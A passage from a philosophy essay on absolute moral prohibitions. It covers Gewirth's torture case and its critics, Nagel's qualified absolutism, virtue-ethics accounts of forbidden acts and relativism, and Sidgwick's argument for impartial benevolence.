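Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires people to respect others' rights as well as their own. These rights include a right to receive help from people who can give it without comparable loss to themselves.

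The step from the third claim to the fourth is the most controversial. A chess player wants to keep her queen and may need it to win, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to take it. Gewirth would reply that nobody can give up freedom and well-being as they can give up a game of chess. That makes an agent's need more urgent, but an amoral agent might still think only that he must stop others from interfering, without claiming a right against them. If Gewirth can justify this step, he has an answer to Schopenhauer, because even someone who had never heard of the Ten Commandments would have to accept the principle.

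### Abrams and his mother

Equal rights need not be absolute, but in a 1981 article, *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, reprinted in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992), Gewirth argued that some are. He called a right absolute if nobody can ever be justified in infringing it. Like an absolute prohibition, such a right may have conditions but no exception for disasters. Gewirth added that the conditions, such as the right-holder's innocence, must be morally justified and make sense to ordinary people.

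Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an 'absolute right'?*, similarly distinguishes what a right covers from whether anything can override it once it applies. Her example is the European Convention on Human Rights, whose ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute in law. Judges may have to decide whether some treatment is bad enough to count as degrading, but if it is, the state cannot justify it by pleading good reasons.

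In Gewirth's test case, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a distant city unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several prominent residents, and a scientist they kidnapped has confirmed that the weapons are real. Gewirth concluded that Abrams must refuse.

Consequentialists often argue that if respecting a right would lead to a disaster, and the disaster must not happen, then people should not respect the right. Gewirth answered with a parallel argument that if infringing a right would be unspeakably evil, and such evil must not happen, then people should always respect the right. The disaster is an effect of respecting the right, whereas the evil in Gewirth's argument is the torture itself. His reply shows that consequentialists cannot win just by pointing to a horrible outcome. But if both the torture and the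 destruction of the city must not happen, Gewirth needs a further reason for Abrams to prevent the torture rather than the destruction.

He considered three familiar reasons and thought none of them sufficient. If Abrams tortured his mother, he would intend her death, whereas if he refused, he would only foresee the deaths in the city. But manufacturers who put carcinogens in food are responsible for the deaths they cause, even though they don't intend them. By refusing, Abrams would only let the residents die, but someone who could save a drowning man by throwing him a rope and doesn't is also to blame. Abrams would fail to respect his mother if he tortured her, but he might also fail to respect thousands of people if he could save them and let them die.

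Gewirth therefore added the "principle of the intervening action." If one person's action or inaction leads to harm only because someone else, knowing the circumstances, chooses to cause that harm, responsibility for it passes to the second person. Critics told Martin Luther King Jr. that he was responsible for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. On Gewirth's principle, the people who attacked the demonstrators were responsible. Similarly, the terrorists are responsible for destroying the city, and the rioters, not the judge, for killing the ten.

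### Objections to the intervening action

Jerrold Levinson criticised Gewirth's argument in the same journal in 1982, and Gewirth replied later that year in *There are absolute rights* (1982). The principle of the intervening action is the most obvious target for criticism. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests it on two variations of the story. In one, the terrorists ask Abrams only to wash their car. If he refuses, the terrorists still choose to destroy the city, so on Gewirth's principle he is not responsible for the deaths. Yet it would be outrageous for him to let the city be destroyed because he did not want to wash a car.

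In Green's other variation, Abrams gives in and tortures his mother. His choice then comes between the terrorists' threat and her death, so the principle seems to imply that the terrorists are not responsible for her death, although they demanded it. Students at Pomona College, where Green taught, suggested applying the principle only when somebody's rights are at stake. According to a class page from the college, this restriction needs a justification, since a principle that gives wrong answers about responsibility in other cases may also give wrong answers when rights are at stake.

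Gewirth's own article contains a similar difficulty. He accepted that if somebody threatens to kill hostages unless you break a relatively unimportant promise, you should obviously break it. But the killer's choice intervenes in this case too. The hostages' lives are therefore a reason to act even though someone else would do the killing, so Gewirth needs another explanation of why Abrams may not save the city.

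Gewirth argues that nobody can justifiably protect a right by violating another right that is at least equally important. A life is more important than a minor promise, but the mother's right to life is as important as any resident's. The residents therefore have no right to have Abrams kill her for their sake, and Gewirth adds that their numbers make no difference. His argument would also apply if there were no rioters to blame and the judge could save ten people from a flood only by killing the prisoner. A consequentialist would deny that ten equal rights count for no more than one, and the principle of the intervening action does not help to decide who is right.

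Gewirth also tried to make his position less harsh by contrasting an abstract absolutist, who sees only two options and cares about staying innocent, with a concrete absolutist, who looks for other options. The concrete absolutist would remind Abrams that the terrorists may not keep their word and may make further demands, as Hitler did after Munich. He would also advise the authorities to negotiate and search for the bombs. This is sensible advice, but it does not tell Abrams what to do if all of it fails. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) reasonably concludes that a concrete absolutist would then still tell him to refuse.

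Gewirth finally extended the right beyond mothers and sons, holding that every innocent person has an absolute right not to be the intended victim of a homicidal project. The word "project" implies a deliberate plan, so the rule covers the judge, who would have to plan the false charge and the execution, but not a tram driver whose brakes fail and who must suddenly choose between killing one person and killing five. Gewirth's answer is therefore "never", but he can derive it from his theory only if several people's rights do not outweigh one person's equal right.

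### Nagel on what people do to one another

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote *War and Massacre* (1972) during the Vietnam War, when officials were defending attacks on villages as militarily necessary. The paper distinguishes the utilitarian's concern with what will happen from the absolutist's concern with what one is doing. An absolutist can try to bring about the best outcome, but not by murder or torture.

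Nagel pointed out that there cannot be an absolute prohibition on bringing about an innocent person's death. If there is only enough medicine for one of two patients, one will die whatever the doctor does, but the doctor who treats one patient does not kill the other. By contrast, pilots who bomb a village of a hundred people to kill twenty guerrillas do kill the civilians, even if their government calls those deaths a side effect. Nagel thought such attacks show how easily people misuse the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths. He preferred the simpler distinction between what someone does to people and what happens to them as a result.

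Nagel also explained why an absolutist may not commit one murder to prevent several. In his view, an absolutist must never commit murder, whatever the consequences, but need not use every possible means to prevent other people's murders. If murder were simply the worst thing in the world, it would make sense to have as few murders as possible, even if that meant committing one.

This may make absolutists seem to care more about their own moral purity than about other people's lives, a charge that Geach thought only belief in God could answer. Nagel answers that murder makes people impure only because it is already wrong, so the wish to stay pure cannot be the basic reason against it. If hanging the prisoner were the right thing to do, a judge who did it would not be sacrificing his integrity. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but Nagel still had to explain what makes murder wrong.

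Nagel suggested that hostility must be a response to something about the person who suffers it. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue about the fare, but it is inappropriate to mock his accent or flatten his tyres. Soldiers may shoot at a man who is throwing grenades at them, but may not machine-gun his wife and children to distract him, because the family are not threatening anyone. Nagel therefore took "innocent" to mean "currently harmless", which protects a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city but not a reluctant conscript driving a tank. Outside war, this definition might also protect a murderer in a secure cell, so anyone who accepts capital punishment would need a different one.

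Nagel connected this idea with what one could say to the victim. A rescuer could tell someone on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others." Nagel thought that nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. The judge would have to tell the prisoner something similar, since he would be hanging the prisoner because of what the crowd wants and not because of anything about the prisoner himself.

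However, a utilitarian might be willing to tell the prisoner that ten lives are worth more than one, and expect a reasonable prisoner to agree. Nagel admitted that, for this reason, his suggestion "does not take us very far." He thought that treating someone horribly creates a special relation to that person, which may require its own justification. This is an attractive explanation of why the prisoner has a stronger complaint than the ten people the judge fails to save, but it doesn't show that the complaint always outweighs their deaths.

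### Situations with no innocent course

Nagel offered only "a somewhat qualified defense of absolutism". He thought people should keep to its restrictions unless the utilitarian reasons for breaking them are overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. A prediction that a riot would kill ten people would probably not meet this condition, so the judge should refuse. Nagel thought it might become impossible to keep refusing if the choice were between one prisoner and a whole nation.

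Nagel's view resembles threshold deontology but differs from it, because he thought that killing the prisoner "does not become all right" however many lives are at stake, and that the judge could not claim to be justified. He thought refusing might be wrong too. He therefore held that killing the prisoner is never justified, which is a weaker claim than saying that the judge must never do it.

Nagel compared such cases to becoming engaged to two people, which forces a person to break a promise. That predicament is not very disturbing, because it is the person's own fault. Donagan would agree, but he thought innocent people never face such choices. Nagel suspected that they sometimes do, either because of someone else's actions or because the world is like that. In his view, we already knew that the world was a bad place, and "it may be an evil place as well". He saw that such dilemmas contradict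 the principle that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do.

Tollefsen and Donagan could reply that the judge can always avoid doing wrong by refusing. That would settle the matter if forbidden acts were the only serious wrongs. But Nagel's dilemma arises because letting a nation die can also seem wrong, and absolutists need an argument that it isn't. Nagel's position, however, gives little help to a judge who has to decide, because even if both options are wrong, he may still want to know which is worse.

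In 1978, the American legal scholar Charles Fried wrote that one could imagine extreme cases in which killing an innocent person might save a whole nation. He later took a firmer position in *Heaven*, where he defended an absolute ban on torture, even if a captured terrorist might know where to find an atomic bomb in Chicago. He found his earlier words particularly disturbing.

### Whether human worth needs God

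Kant and Donagan based their prohibitions on respect for human beings as rational creatures. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff and the legal scholar Michael Perry doubt that a secular theory can explain why all human beings deserve such respect. Perry argued in *The Idea of Human Rights* (1998) that the belief that every human being is sacred is inescapably religious. In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), Wolterstorff objected that theories like Kant's base people's worth on a capacity for rational action, which infants and people with severe dementia lack. He thought God's love for every human being gives each an equal worth that no illness can remove. Miller, who believes in God, was not convinced by either, and wrote in *Public Discourse* that it had become "trendy" to hold that only theistic ethics can succeed.

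Wolterstorff's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants the prohibition to protect everyone. Gewirth extended rights to people who can be expected to act in the future, which would cover most infants but not someone with advanced dementia. A Kantian might say that all human beings deserve respect because they belong to a rational kind, but it is not obvious why this should matter so much. Nagel has a better reply because he based his restrictions on relations between people, not on a ranking of their abilities. People can be owed a justification even if they cannot understand it. Nagel thought, for example, that a surgeon could tell an unwilling child that the operation is meant to help, and that the child would see this if he were able to understand.

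A secular philosopher could also question how God's love creates worth. If God loves people because they are worth loving, their worth does not come from that love. If they have no such worth until God loves them, killing them seems wrong mainly because God cares about them, which leaves out what the killing does to the victim. Wolterstorff could answer that being loved can make someone important, as a child's love can make an old toy worth keeping. But most people think the prisoner matters for his own sake, while the toy matters because of the child.

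The objection also concerns whom the prohibition protects, not whether it has exceptions. The prisoner is presumably a rational adult, so a secular theory that failed to protect infants could still forbid the judge to hang him. If God's love gives the prisoner equal worth, it gives the same worth to each of the ten people in the street. Wolterstorff would therefore need the same further premise as Kant, that nobody may use one person of such worth to save others.

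## Virtue ethics on forbidden acts and on relativism

Virtue ethicists start from what human beings need in order to live well, whereas Kant, Donagan and Gewirth looked for a principle that any rational agent must accept. Anscombe recommended the virtue approach to philosophers who do not believe in a divine lawgiver. Critics doubt that it can forbid anything absolutely, since breaking a rule might sometimes help people to live well. They also suspect that it leads to relativism, since different societies admire different traits. Answering one doubt need not answer the other, because an account of the virtues could be true for every human being and still contain no absolute prohibitions.

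### Aristotle's forbidden acts

Miller appealed to Aristotle's view that virtuous actions avoid excess and deficiency, but some acts have no right amount. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle's examples are adultery, theft and murder, along with feelings such as spite, shamelessness and envy. Aristotle also thought that people should accept death and the most terrible suffering rather than do certain things, such as killing their mother.

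Other ancient philosophers agreed. Reid's *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions* quotes Cicero's view that a wise man would not commit certain acts even to save his country, and that his country would not want him to commit them.

Aristotle believed in a god, but not one who created the world or gave people laws. As O'Brien noted in Public Discourse, Aristotle also never tried to prove these prohibitions from anything more basic.

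The lack of a proof matters because Aristotle relied on the names of the acts, and a judge who favours the hanging can deny that it is murder. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, accepts that there may be a few absolute prohibitions and repeats Aristotle's remark that the names of some acts connote depravity. McPherson objects that this does not explain what makes those acts depraved.

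### Foot's account of the virtues and the gap in it

Foot tried to supply an explanation in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that we judge living things by what their kind of life requires. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but never hunts with it. Humans need to be able to rely on each other, so a person who cannot be trusted is defective too.

The website Moral Apologetics describes Foot's example of an anthropologist who promises a Malayan man never to photograph him. Later the anthropologist could secretly take a valuable picture of him without harming anyone. Foot thought this would still be wrong, because people invented promises to live together better, and promises would be useless for that if they lapsed whenever breaking them was harmless. But she did not consider the obligation to keep a promise absolute.

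She was stricter about torture, which she thought was morally "out" in all circumstances. Her account of human needs doesn't obviously explain this difference. If people need to be safe from torture, they also need to be safe from bombs, and somebody may claim that torturing one prisoner would prevent an explosion.

Anscombe had already noticed this gap. She imagined someone saying, "What we need is such-and-such, which we won't get without doing this", where "this" is an injustice. McPherson compares this to a familiar problem for utilitarians who justify rules by their results. If a rule exists to help people flourish, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when breaking it would help more.

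Anscombe's readers disagree about what she concluded from this. McPherson thinks she was recommending divine law, at least as a supplement to Aristotle. Goldstein argues that she thought an Aristotelian philosophy could eventually support absolute prohibitions without a lawgiver. In a hard case, an Aristotelian asks whether an act would be unjust in the circumstances and, if so, rules it out without asking whether this particular injustice might be a good idea. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) also finds no real paradox in giving up a legal conception of ethics while keeping absolute prohibitions, because a belief in them is not a theory about the foundations of ethics.

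Goldstein is right that people can talk about forbidden acts without mentioning a law. But he accepts that the philosophical work of justifying the prohibitions remained unfinished.

### Acts that nobody could do well

Reid tries to fill the gap by asking which acts a person could not do virtuously. Some acts are reliably bad ways of achieving anything. Pushing into an airport queue, for example, is unfair to the other passengers and doesn't make the plane leave sooner. Other acts, such as torture, have an aim that a virtuous person would reject, since a torturer must intend to cause intense pain. Reid also suggests testing whether we would condemn an act without asking for the reason. We would if we heard that somebody abused a child, but if we heard that forty people died in an Iraqi village, we would want to know how it happened.

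His list of forbidden acts includes fabricating evidence, which the judge would have to do, but it also includes singing along at the opera. Keeping quiet at the opera would be absurd if singing would save somebody's life. The test therefore seems to identify acts that rarely have a good excuse, not only acts that could never have one.

Reid expects this kind of objection and refuses to let far-fetched examples shape his theory. He says that rape never in fact prevents genocide, and that such acts are impermissible "not by logical necessity but by facts about how our world works". This makes his prohibitions depend on consequences more than an absolutist would like. It also offers little help with the judge's case, because a mob could realistically go home once it has a victim.

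Reid has a better argument, based on the concept of justice. Someone who says that justice requires the judge to kill an innocent person to save other innocent people is saying that justice both requires and forbids the same act. But a defender of the hanging could avoid this contradiction by admitting that the act is unjust and appealing to benevolence instead. The judge would then have to choose between two virtues, and Reid would need to explain why justice must take priority.

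Reid also derives absolute rules from people's roles. A patient does not want a doctor to consider whether the patient's organs would be more useful in someone else, and a judge's role might similarly rule out even considering convicting an innocent person. This plausibly explains what judges owe the public. However, as Foot observed, people would be just as horrified if a private individual killed the innocent person to satisfy the mob, so the judge's role cannot be the whole explanation.

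### Lovibond on keeping to an inherited way of life

The British philosopher Sabina Lovibond (2004), in *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises*, accepts that absolute prohibitions can lead to harm. She writes that anyone who never questions some moral requirement will sooner or later cause results "which, by any normal human standards, will count as disastrous" (quoted in McPherson). She does not try to show that God or nature will make up for that harm.

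Lovibond turns instead to the customs of our ethical "ancestors". We have to interpret these customs from our own place in history and examine them critically, remembering our own limitations. She thinks they can give us a code that rules out even considering some actions, though no supreme being ordered it. Some people keep to such a code without hoping that things will turn out well for them. She suggests that they may have become attached to their post and not want to leave it.

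This account believably describes a judge who refuses to hang the prisoner. The judge grew up with the idea that courts do not knowingly execute innocent people, and could not remain the same sort of person after doing it. The account also answers Tollefsen's worry about temptation, because loyalty to a way of life can be as strong as faith.

McPherson asks why anyone should have this moral identity rather than another. People have also been deeply attached to rules against marrying outside their caste. Lovibond can reply that people would give up those rules if they examined them critically. But then a rule's survival depends on the reasons for it, and a utilitarian will ask for the reasons against hanging one person to save ten.

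The philosopher Stuart Hampshire offered one such reason. He thought that when somebody does something outrageous, people feel that a barrier has fallen and nothing is forbidden any more. This argument leaves out the victim, and McPherson objects that it is consequentialist, since it condemns the act because of what might follow.

Reid also takes from Lovibond the idea that a virtuous person faced with a terrible threat can hope that it will not come true. Torture is certain to hurt the prisoner, but it may not produce reliable information, and the bomb may not go off. This is good advice when people exaggerate the danger, but it cannot justify a prohibition that holds even when the danger is real.

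Lovibond also discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Lovibond thinks it is accidental that the threat is to other people and not to Jim. An absolutist like Anscombe holds that people must accept their own destruction rather than do wrong, and a wish to help others merely makes this principle easier to forget. But the difference seems important, because Jim can choose to give up his own life for a principle, whereas the nineteen captives have not agreed to give up theirs. Lovibond allows that moral thinking may need both steadfastness and a more flexible imagination, and that the two may not fit together perfectly.

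### Life as sacred

McPherson thinks these accounts misidentify what makes such acts wrong. Hursthouse wrote that wrongful killing is often wrong because it is callous, not because it violates a right. McPherson replies that this is backwards, since killers are callous because they fail to respond to the value of the person they kill. Foot suggested that morality gives each person a space that others may not invade, and that people secure it for each other through reciprocity. McPherson thinks people would have a claim to that space even without reciprocity.

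He bases his own view on Anscombe's later work, where she distinguished two kinds of virtue. Some, such as honesty about property, exist because they are useful. Others, such as chastity and respect for life, are also useful but have a further value that she called "mystical". She did not mean that only unusual people could perceive this value. Wee (2020), in *Anscombe’s Moral Epistemology and the Relevance of Wittgenstein’s Anti-Scepticism*, quotes her example of a dead body, which everybody knows is not something to leave out for the refuse collectors.

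Anscombe applied this idea to murder. A ban on murder makes life safer, but she found it comic to treat this as the basic objection, because the chief wrong is to the victim, "whose life is not inconvenienced, it just isn't there any more". McPherson concludes that human life is sacred, meaning that it deserves reverence, and that people should therefore treat it as inviolable. This brings back the special moral "ought" that Anscombe had told secular philosophers to give up.

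This is also why he objects that divine law gives people only extrinsic reasons. Believers who don't think murder is wrong simply because God says so should agree that God forbade it because of what human life is.

McPherson gives a convincing account of what is wrong with murder, but it is harder to see why nothing could ever outweigh that wrong. A thing can have value beyond its usefulness without being inviolable. People who revere the dead still allow autopsies. Wee notes that Anscombe even found a "mystical" value in taking part in a democratic vote, including for those on the losing side, but doubts that she meant to attach an absolute prohibition to it. The judge might revere the prisoner and all ten people in the street, and McPherson still has to explain why reverence forbids the judge to kill one person but does not require the judge to save ten.

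Wee suggests that it may be a mistake to ask for such an explanation. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe, thought that some beliefs are like the hinges on which a door turns. For example, whenever we examine evidence about the past, we take for granted that the earth existed long before we were born, rather than inferring it from evidence. Wee thinks the ban on killing the innocent has a similar place in ethics and is part of what makes our actions intelligible.

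This fits Anscombe's remark about the "corrupt mind", which the philosopher Brad Hooker criticised for begging the question. Lovibond answers that Anscombe was declining to argue, not offering an argument. That defends Anscombe against the charge, but it doesn't show that the ban is a hinge. Someone who doubted that the earth was old would struggle to say anything sensible about history, whereas Ross doubted that the ban was absolute and still wrote intelligibly about promises, gratitude and punishment.

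### Whether the sacred needs God

McPherson rejects divine law as the basis of the prohibition, but he thinks a sense of the sacred needs support from an account of what human beings are. Theists have one, since they believe that God made people in God's image, to know and love God and each other. If people are only the result of blind processes, McPherson finds it hard to see why anyone ought to revere them, whatever anyone feels. The utilitarian Peter Singer instead compares solemn talk of special human dignity to the emperor's new clothes, which seem real only as long as people are too intimidated to question them.

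Other philosophers have tried to keep the reverence without the theology. Cora Diamond writes of a sense of mystery about human origins and fate that connects us with the dead, the unborn and people who cannot speak. Raimond Gaita describes working in a psychiatric ward at seventeen and watching a nun visit the patients. Her manner showed him that he had missed how fully human they were. He thinks people can see this without sharing her faith, but that only religious people can speak seriously of the sacred. In his view, others should call every human being "inestimably precious".

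McPherson finds another possibility in Thomas Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). Nagel suggests that the universe did not produce conscious beings by accident. He sees each human life as part of a long process "of the universe gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself". This would give human beings a special place in the world even without a creator. McPherson wonders whether a purpose makes sense if nobody intended it. Nagel is not confident that it does, but sees no reason why it could not.

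If Nagel is right, reverence for human life need not depend on God. It may not require the universe to have a purpose either. People think a toothache is worth relieving without asking whether it is part of a cosmic plan, and the harm to a murder victim seems at least as clear.

Like Wolterstorff's appeal to God's love, Nagel's theory does not give the judge a rule without exceptions. If human beings matter because the universe becomes aware of itself through them, a riot that kills ten people destroys more of that awareness than one execution does.

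### Nussbaum on shared problems and rival answers

A virtue that forbids nothing absolutely might still be a virtue for everyone. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987) complained that modern writers, including Foot, Williams and MacIntyre, associated the virtues with relativism, though none of them was simply a relativist. She found this odd because Aristotle thought there was one account of the human good and used it to criticise the customs of Greek cities.

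She argues that Aristotle did more than list the traits that Greeks admired, since many of the virtues he described had no name in Greek. He began each time with a part of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices, such as danger, bodily appetites or the distribution of scarce goods, and asked what it would be to choose well there. Courage is at first defined only as whatever disposition leads people to act well in the face of danger, and moderation as whatever disposition leads them to manage their appetites well. The next task is to find out what these dispositions are.

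Nussbaum compares this to the way people learned about thunder. They heard a noise and named it, so that "thunder" meant "That noise in the clouds, whatever it is." Some thought Zeus made the noise, and scientists later gave a better explanation, but they were all talking about the same thing. Similarly, two societies with different ideas of courage may be giving different answers to the same question, in which case one of them can be wrong.

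Her hardest example is how people should regard their own worth. Aristotle admired the "great-souled" man, who deserves great honours and knows it. This sounds more like a portrait of a Greek gentleman than a universal ideal. Christians admired humility instead, and thought people should recognise how weak and sinful they are. A relativist might say that each society had a virtue the other lacked. Nussbaum replies that everyone has some attitude to their own worth, and that greatness of soul and humility are rival accounts of the right one. Writers after Aristotle treated them this way. The Stoics used "greatness of soul" for indifference to wealth and other external goods, and Christian writers then connected it with contempt for earthly life.

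But a shared question can have more than one answer. Nussbaum admits that the comparison with thunder is imperfect, because people hear thunder itself but experience only the situations that call for a virtue, rather than the virtue itself. She would accept several good answers, provided that discussion can eliminate bad ones. Friends in England and ancient Athens, for example, visited each other in different ways, and both could have been good friends. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* (2021) tries out this method by criticising Aristotle's account of friendship and comparing it with a modern alternative.

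The objection Nussbaum takes most seriously is that the experiences themselves may differ between cultures. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the Greeks treated sexual desire much like hunger, as something to master, and attached little moral importance to whether a man desired men or women. It would therefore be naive to think they were taking part in modern debates about homosexuality. The Stoics went further and claimed that people learn to see even pain as bad. On their account, babies cry at birth, adults rush to comfort them, and the babies conclude that something bad has happened.

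Nussbaum accepts that culture influences all experience but thinks relativists exaggerate the differences. Everyone knows they will die, and everyone needs food. She also finds the Stoic story about babies highly implausible. Modern readers can care about the choices in Sophocles' *Antigone* even though its ideas about death and women are foreign to them, and people from different countries can discuss hunger without first agreeing on a theory. This is a good reply about bodies and basic needs but a weaker one about one's own worth, because a Christian who believes in original sin and a Greek who does not may disagree about what kind of being has that worth.

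Marxists could object that some virtues belong only to imperfect societies. Generosity, for example, seems to require private property, which people might abolish. Nussbaum leaves that case open but doubts that any society could remove the need for justice and courage.

Nussbaum's theory is objectivist but not absolutist. One of Aristotle's examples of a stupid law is from the city of Cyme, where a court automatically convicted a man of murder if his accuser brought enough relatives as witnesses. Nussbaum thinks people anywhere can see that this law was unjust. But she also thinks rules only summarize wise decisions in particular cases, and that a good person may have to revise them. The law in Cyme condemned innocent people for no good purpose. Someone could reject it on Nussbaum's grounds and still be undecided about a judge who hangs one innocent person to save ten.

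### Human nature as the standard

Foot and Hursthouse would look to human nature to decide between rival accounts of a virtue. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse argued that we judge social animals by how well they are equipped to survive, continue their species, enjoy life in the way characteristic of their kind, and help their group function. Human beings are different because they can act for reasons, but she thought a character trait is a virtue in them only if it generally serves these ends. If a society admired a trait that made its members miserable and unable to trust each other, it would be mistaken.

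However, nature may not support the traits we call virtues. Groups can function well while treating outsiders cruelly, and our ancestors may have survived partly because their groups did. The prisoner's town might function better after the hanging. Hursthouse could answer that people willing to sacrifice a neighbour cannot trust each other, but this is less persuasive if the prisoner is a stranger or a member of a despised minority.

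Williams raised a related objection to Aristotle's belief that human capacities fit together in one best kind of life. He argued that evolution gives us no reason to expect this, and may have left people with conflicting drives that no way of life can satisfy together. Hursthouse took this possibility seriously, and denied that she was deriving ethics from neutral biology. In her view, people can examine their beliefs about the virtues only from within an ethical outlook, using some of those beliefs to test others. That makes her account more credible as a description of moral thinking, but less persuasive to somebody who starts from a very different outlook.

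### MacIntyre on how one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre thought there was no neutral standpoint from which to judge between moral traditions, but he denied that relativism follows. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that a tradition can fail by its own standards. In what he called an epistemological crisis, its members find that their methods no longer solve problems they consider important, or that their attempts to solve them produce contradictions.

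To get out of such a crisis, they need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the old ideas could not, and preserve enough of the tradition for it to continue. Sometimes they find these ideas in a rival tradition, which they must learn from the inside, like a second native language. If the rival can explain their failure and they cannot, they have reason, by their own standards, to admit it is superior. MacIntyre saw this in the history of physics, where Galileo and Newton solved problems that medieval thinkers could not and showed why those thinkers had got stuck. He thought Aquinas had done something similar in ethics by combining Aristotle with Augustine.

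Suppose the people of the judge's town have always handed over a victim to angry crowds because they value peace above everything. The crowds learn that rioting works, and riots become more common. People in a neighbouring town that never convicts the innocent can explain what went wrong. The first town then has a reason to change that does not depend on its neighbour's values.

But this reason concerns peace, and it would disappear if handing over victims kept the crowds quiet. A tradition that keeps the peace by sacrificing innocent people may never reach a crisis. Two traditions might also each solve their own problems indefinitely, so that neither defeats the other. MacIntyre could reply that nobody can know that this will happen, and that members of both traditions should keep claiming that their beliefs are true. This reply is enough to reject the relativist's confidence that no tradition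 is better than another, but it doesn't guarantee that the better one will win or that it will contain absolute prohibitions.

### Williams on the contingency of ethical outlooks

Williams doubted that changes in ethics usually follow MacIntyre's pattern. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he discussed how liberal ideas of equality replaced the belief in a fixed social order. Liberals can explain why their ideas prevailed, but they cannot show that they won an argument, because the two sides did not share the standards an argument would need. In physics, by contrast, the later theory can explain what the earlier scientists were trying to do and why they failed.

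If this is right, people hold their ethical outlook partly because of historical events that could have gone differently. Williams observed in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that ethical ideas require "a recognition of their authority", which can seem to conflict with this contingency. McPherson takes the conflict as a reason to look for something in the world that makes human life worthy of reverence. He thinks that without it, people could still care deeply about kindness but could not say that everyone ought to.

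That conclusion seems too strong. Someone may believe in evolution only because of where they grew up, and the belief is still true. The history of a belief matters more if nothing else supports it, as Williams suspected of many ethical beliefs. But Nussbaum's examples suggest that some of these beliefs have other support. People can explain what is wrong with Cyme's homicide law by describing what it did to defendants, without mentioning their own upbringing.

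Williams was not a straightforward relativist either. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he held that relativism makes sense only at a distance. It may be pointless to ask whether a medieval samurai lived wrongly, because nobody today could take up that life. But when two societies meet and each could adopt the other's ways, their members have to judge those ways. The judge and the rioters live in the same town, so this relativism gives the judge no reason to treat the rioters' demand as merely a different custom.

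Williams also thought that people could recognise that their outlook is contingent without giving it up. A judge might accept that horror at hanging an innocent person is a product of history, and still have no better set of convictions from which to reject it. Someone who urges the judge to count each life equally and save the ten is in the same position, because the ideal of impartial concern is a product of history too.

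## Deriving consequentialism from impartial reason

Some philosophers think that reason requires impartial concern, and that such concern is therefore more than a product of history. They can then argue that anyone who starts without God or sacred rules should become a consequentialist. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not God exists, and nobody's pain matters more than anyone else's. It then seems reasonable to do whatever leaves people best off overall. A rule that forbids this, such as the rule against hanging the innocent, seems to need a justification that religion once supplied.

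### Sidgwick's axioms

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) gave the classic version of this argument. His *Methods of Ethics* (1874) sets out principles he considered as self-evident as mathematical axioms. His axiom of justice is that nobody may treat another person in a way that it would be wrong for that person to treat them, unless their natures or circumstances differ in a relevant way. His axiom of prudence is that nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, unless the later good is less certain. His axiom of benevolence is that each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller or harder to know or attain.

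Sidgwick's argument for consequentialism depends mainly on benevolence, because justice only requires treating similar cases alike. A judge who would never hang an innocent person can meet that requirement, and so can one who would always do it to save ten. Sidgwick derived benevolence from two further claims: that no individual's good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being should aim at good in general, not merely at a part of it. He needed both, because someone could agree that a stranger's good matters as much as their own and still ask why they must promote it.

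Sidgwick compared universal good with the good of a single person. A person's good consists of goods at different times, and none counts for less just because it comes later. He thought universal good likewise consists of the goods of different individuals, and none counts for less just because it belongs to someone else.

Sidgwick did not find "I ought to keep my promises" self-evident. Ross did, and he also compared moral principles with mathematical axioms, so Sidgwick needed another argument against rules like Ross's. Sidgwick admitted that, for people who already accept other moral principles, his reasoning shows only that benevolence is one axiom, not the supreme one. Utilitarians must also show that the other principles depend on it. He argued that common sense allows exceptions to truthfulness, that the idea of justice is vague, and that ordinary rules conflict. People therefore need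 a further principle to settle hard cases, and he thought they naturally turn to the general happiness.

This argument works well for promises but less well for the prisoner. "Never execute someone you know to be innocent" is not vague, and a judge can always obey it by refusing. Sidgwick could reply that most people would allow an exception, as Ross did, if the disaster were big enough. But that would show only that the prohibition has a limit, not that it depends on happiness.

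The axiom of benevolence also does not specify what is good, so Sidgwick argued separately that only happiness is ultimately good. On reflection, it seemed clear to him that things such as knowledge have no ultimate value apart from the experiences that come with them. John Stuart Mill had argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone together. Sidgwick objected that if each person desires only their own happiness, there may be nobody who desires the general happiness, and that Mill needed the axiom of benevolence to fill this gap.

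### The egoist's way out

An egoist can escape Sidgwick's argument by claiming only that each person ought to pursue their own happiness. The argument works against egoists who claim that their happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because other people's happiness is equally good from that point of view. Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he could not prove that it is irrelevant to what each person should pursue. He concluded that reason supports both self-interest and benevolence, a conflict he called the dualism of practical reason.

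More than a century later, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012) that reason supports only impartiality. They think evolution explains away the beliefs that favour oneself and one's relatives, but not the belief in universal benevolence. *Evolution and impartiality* argues in reply that their reasoning would also undermine the belief that suffering is bad. Their later book, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews under the title *The Point of View of the Universe*, defends act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much good as possible.

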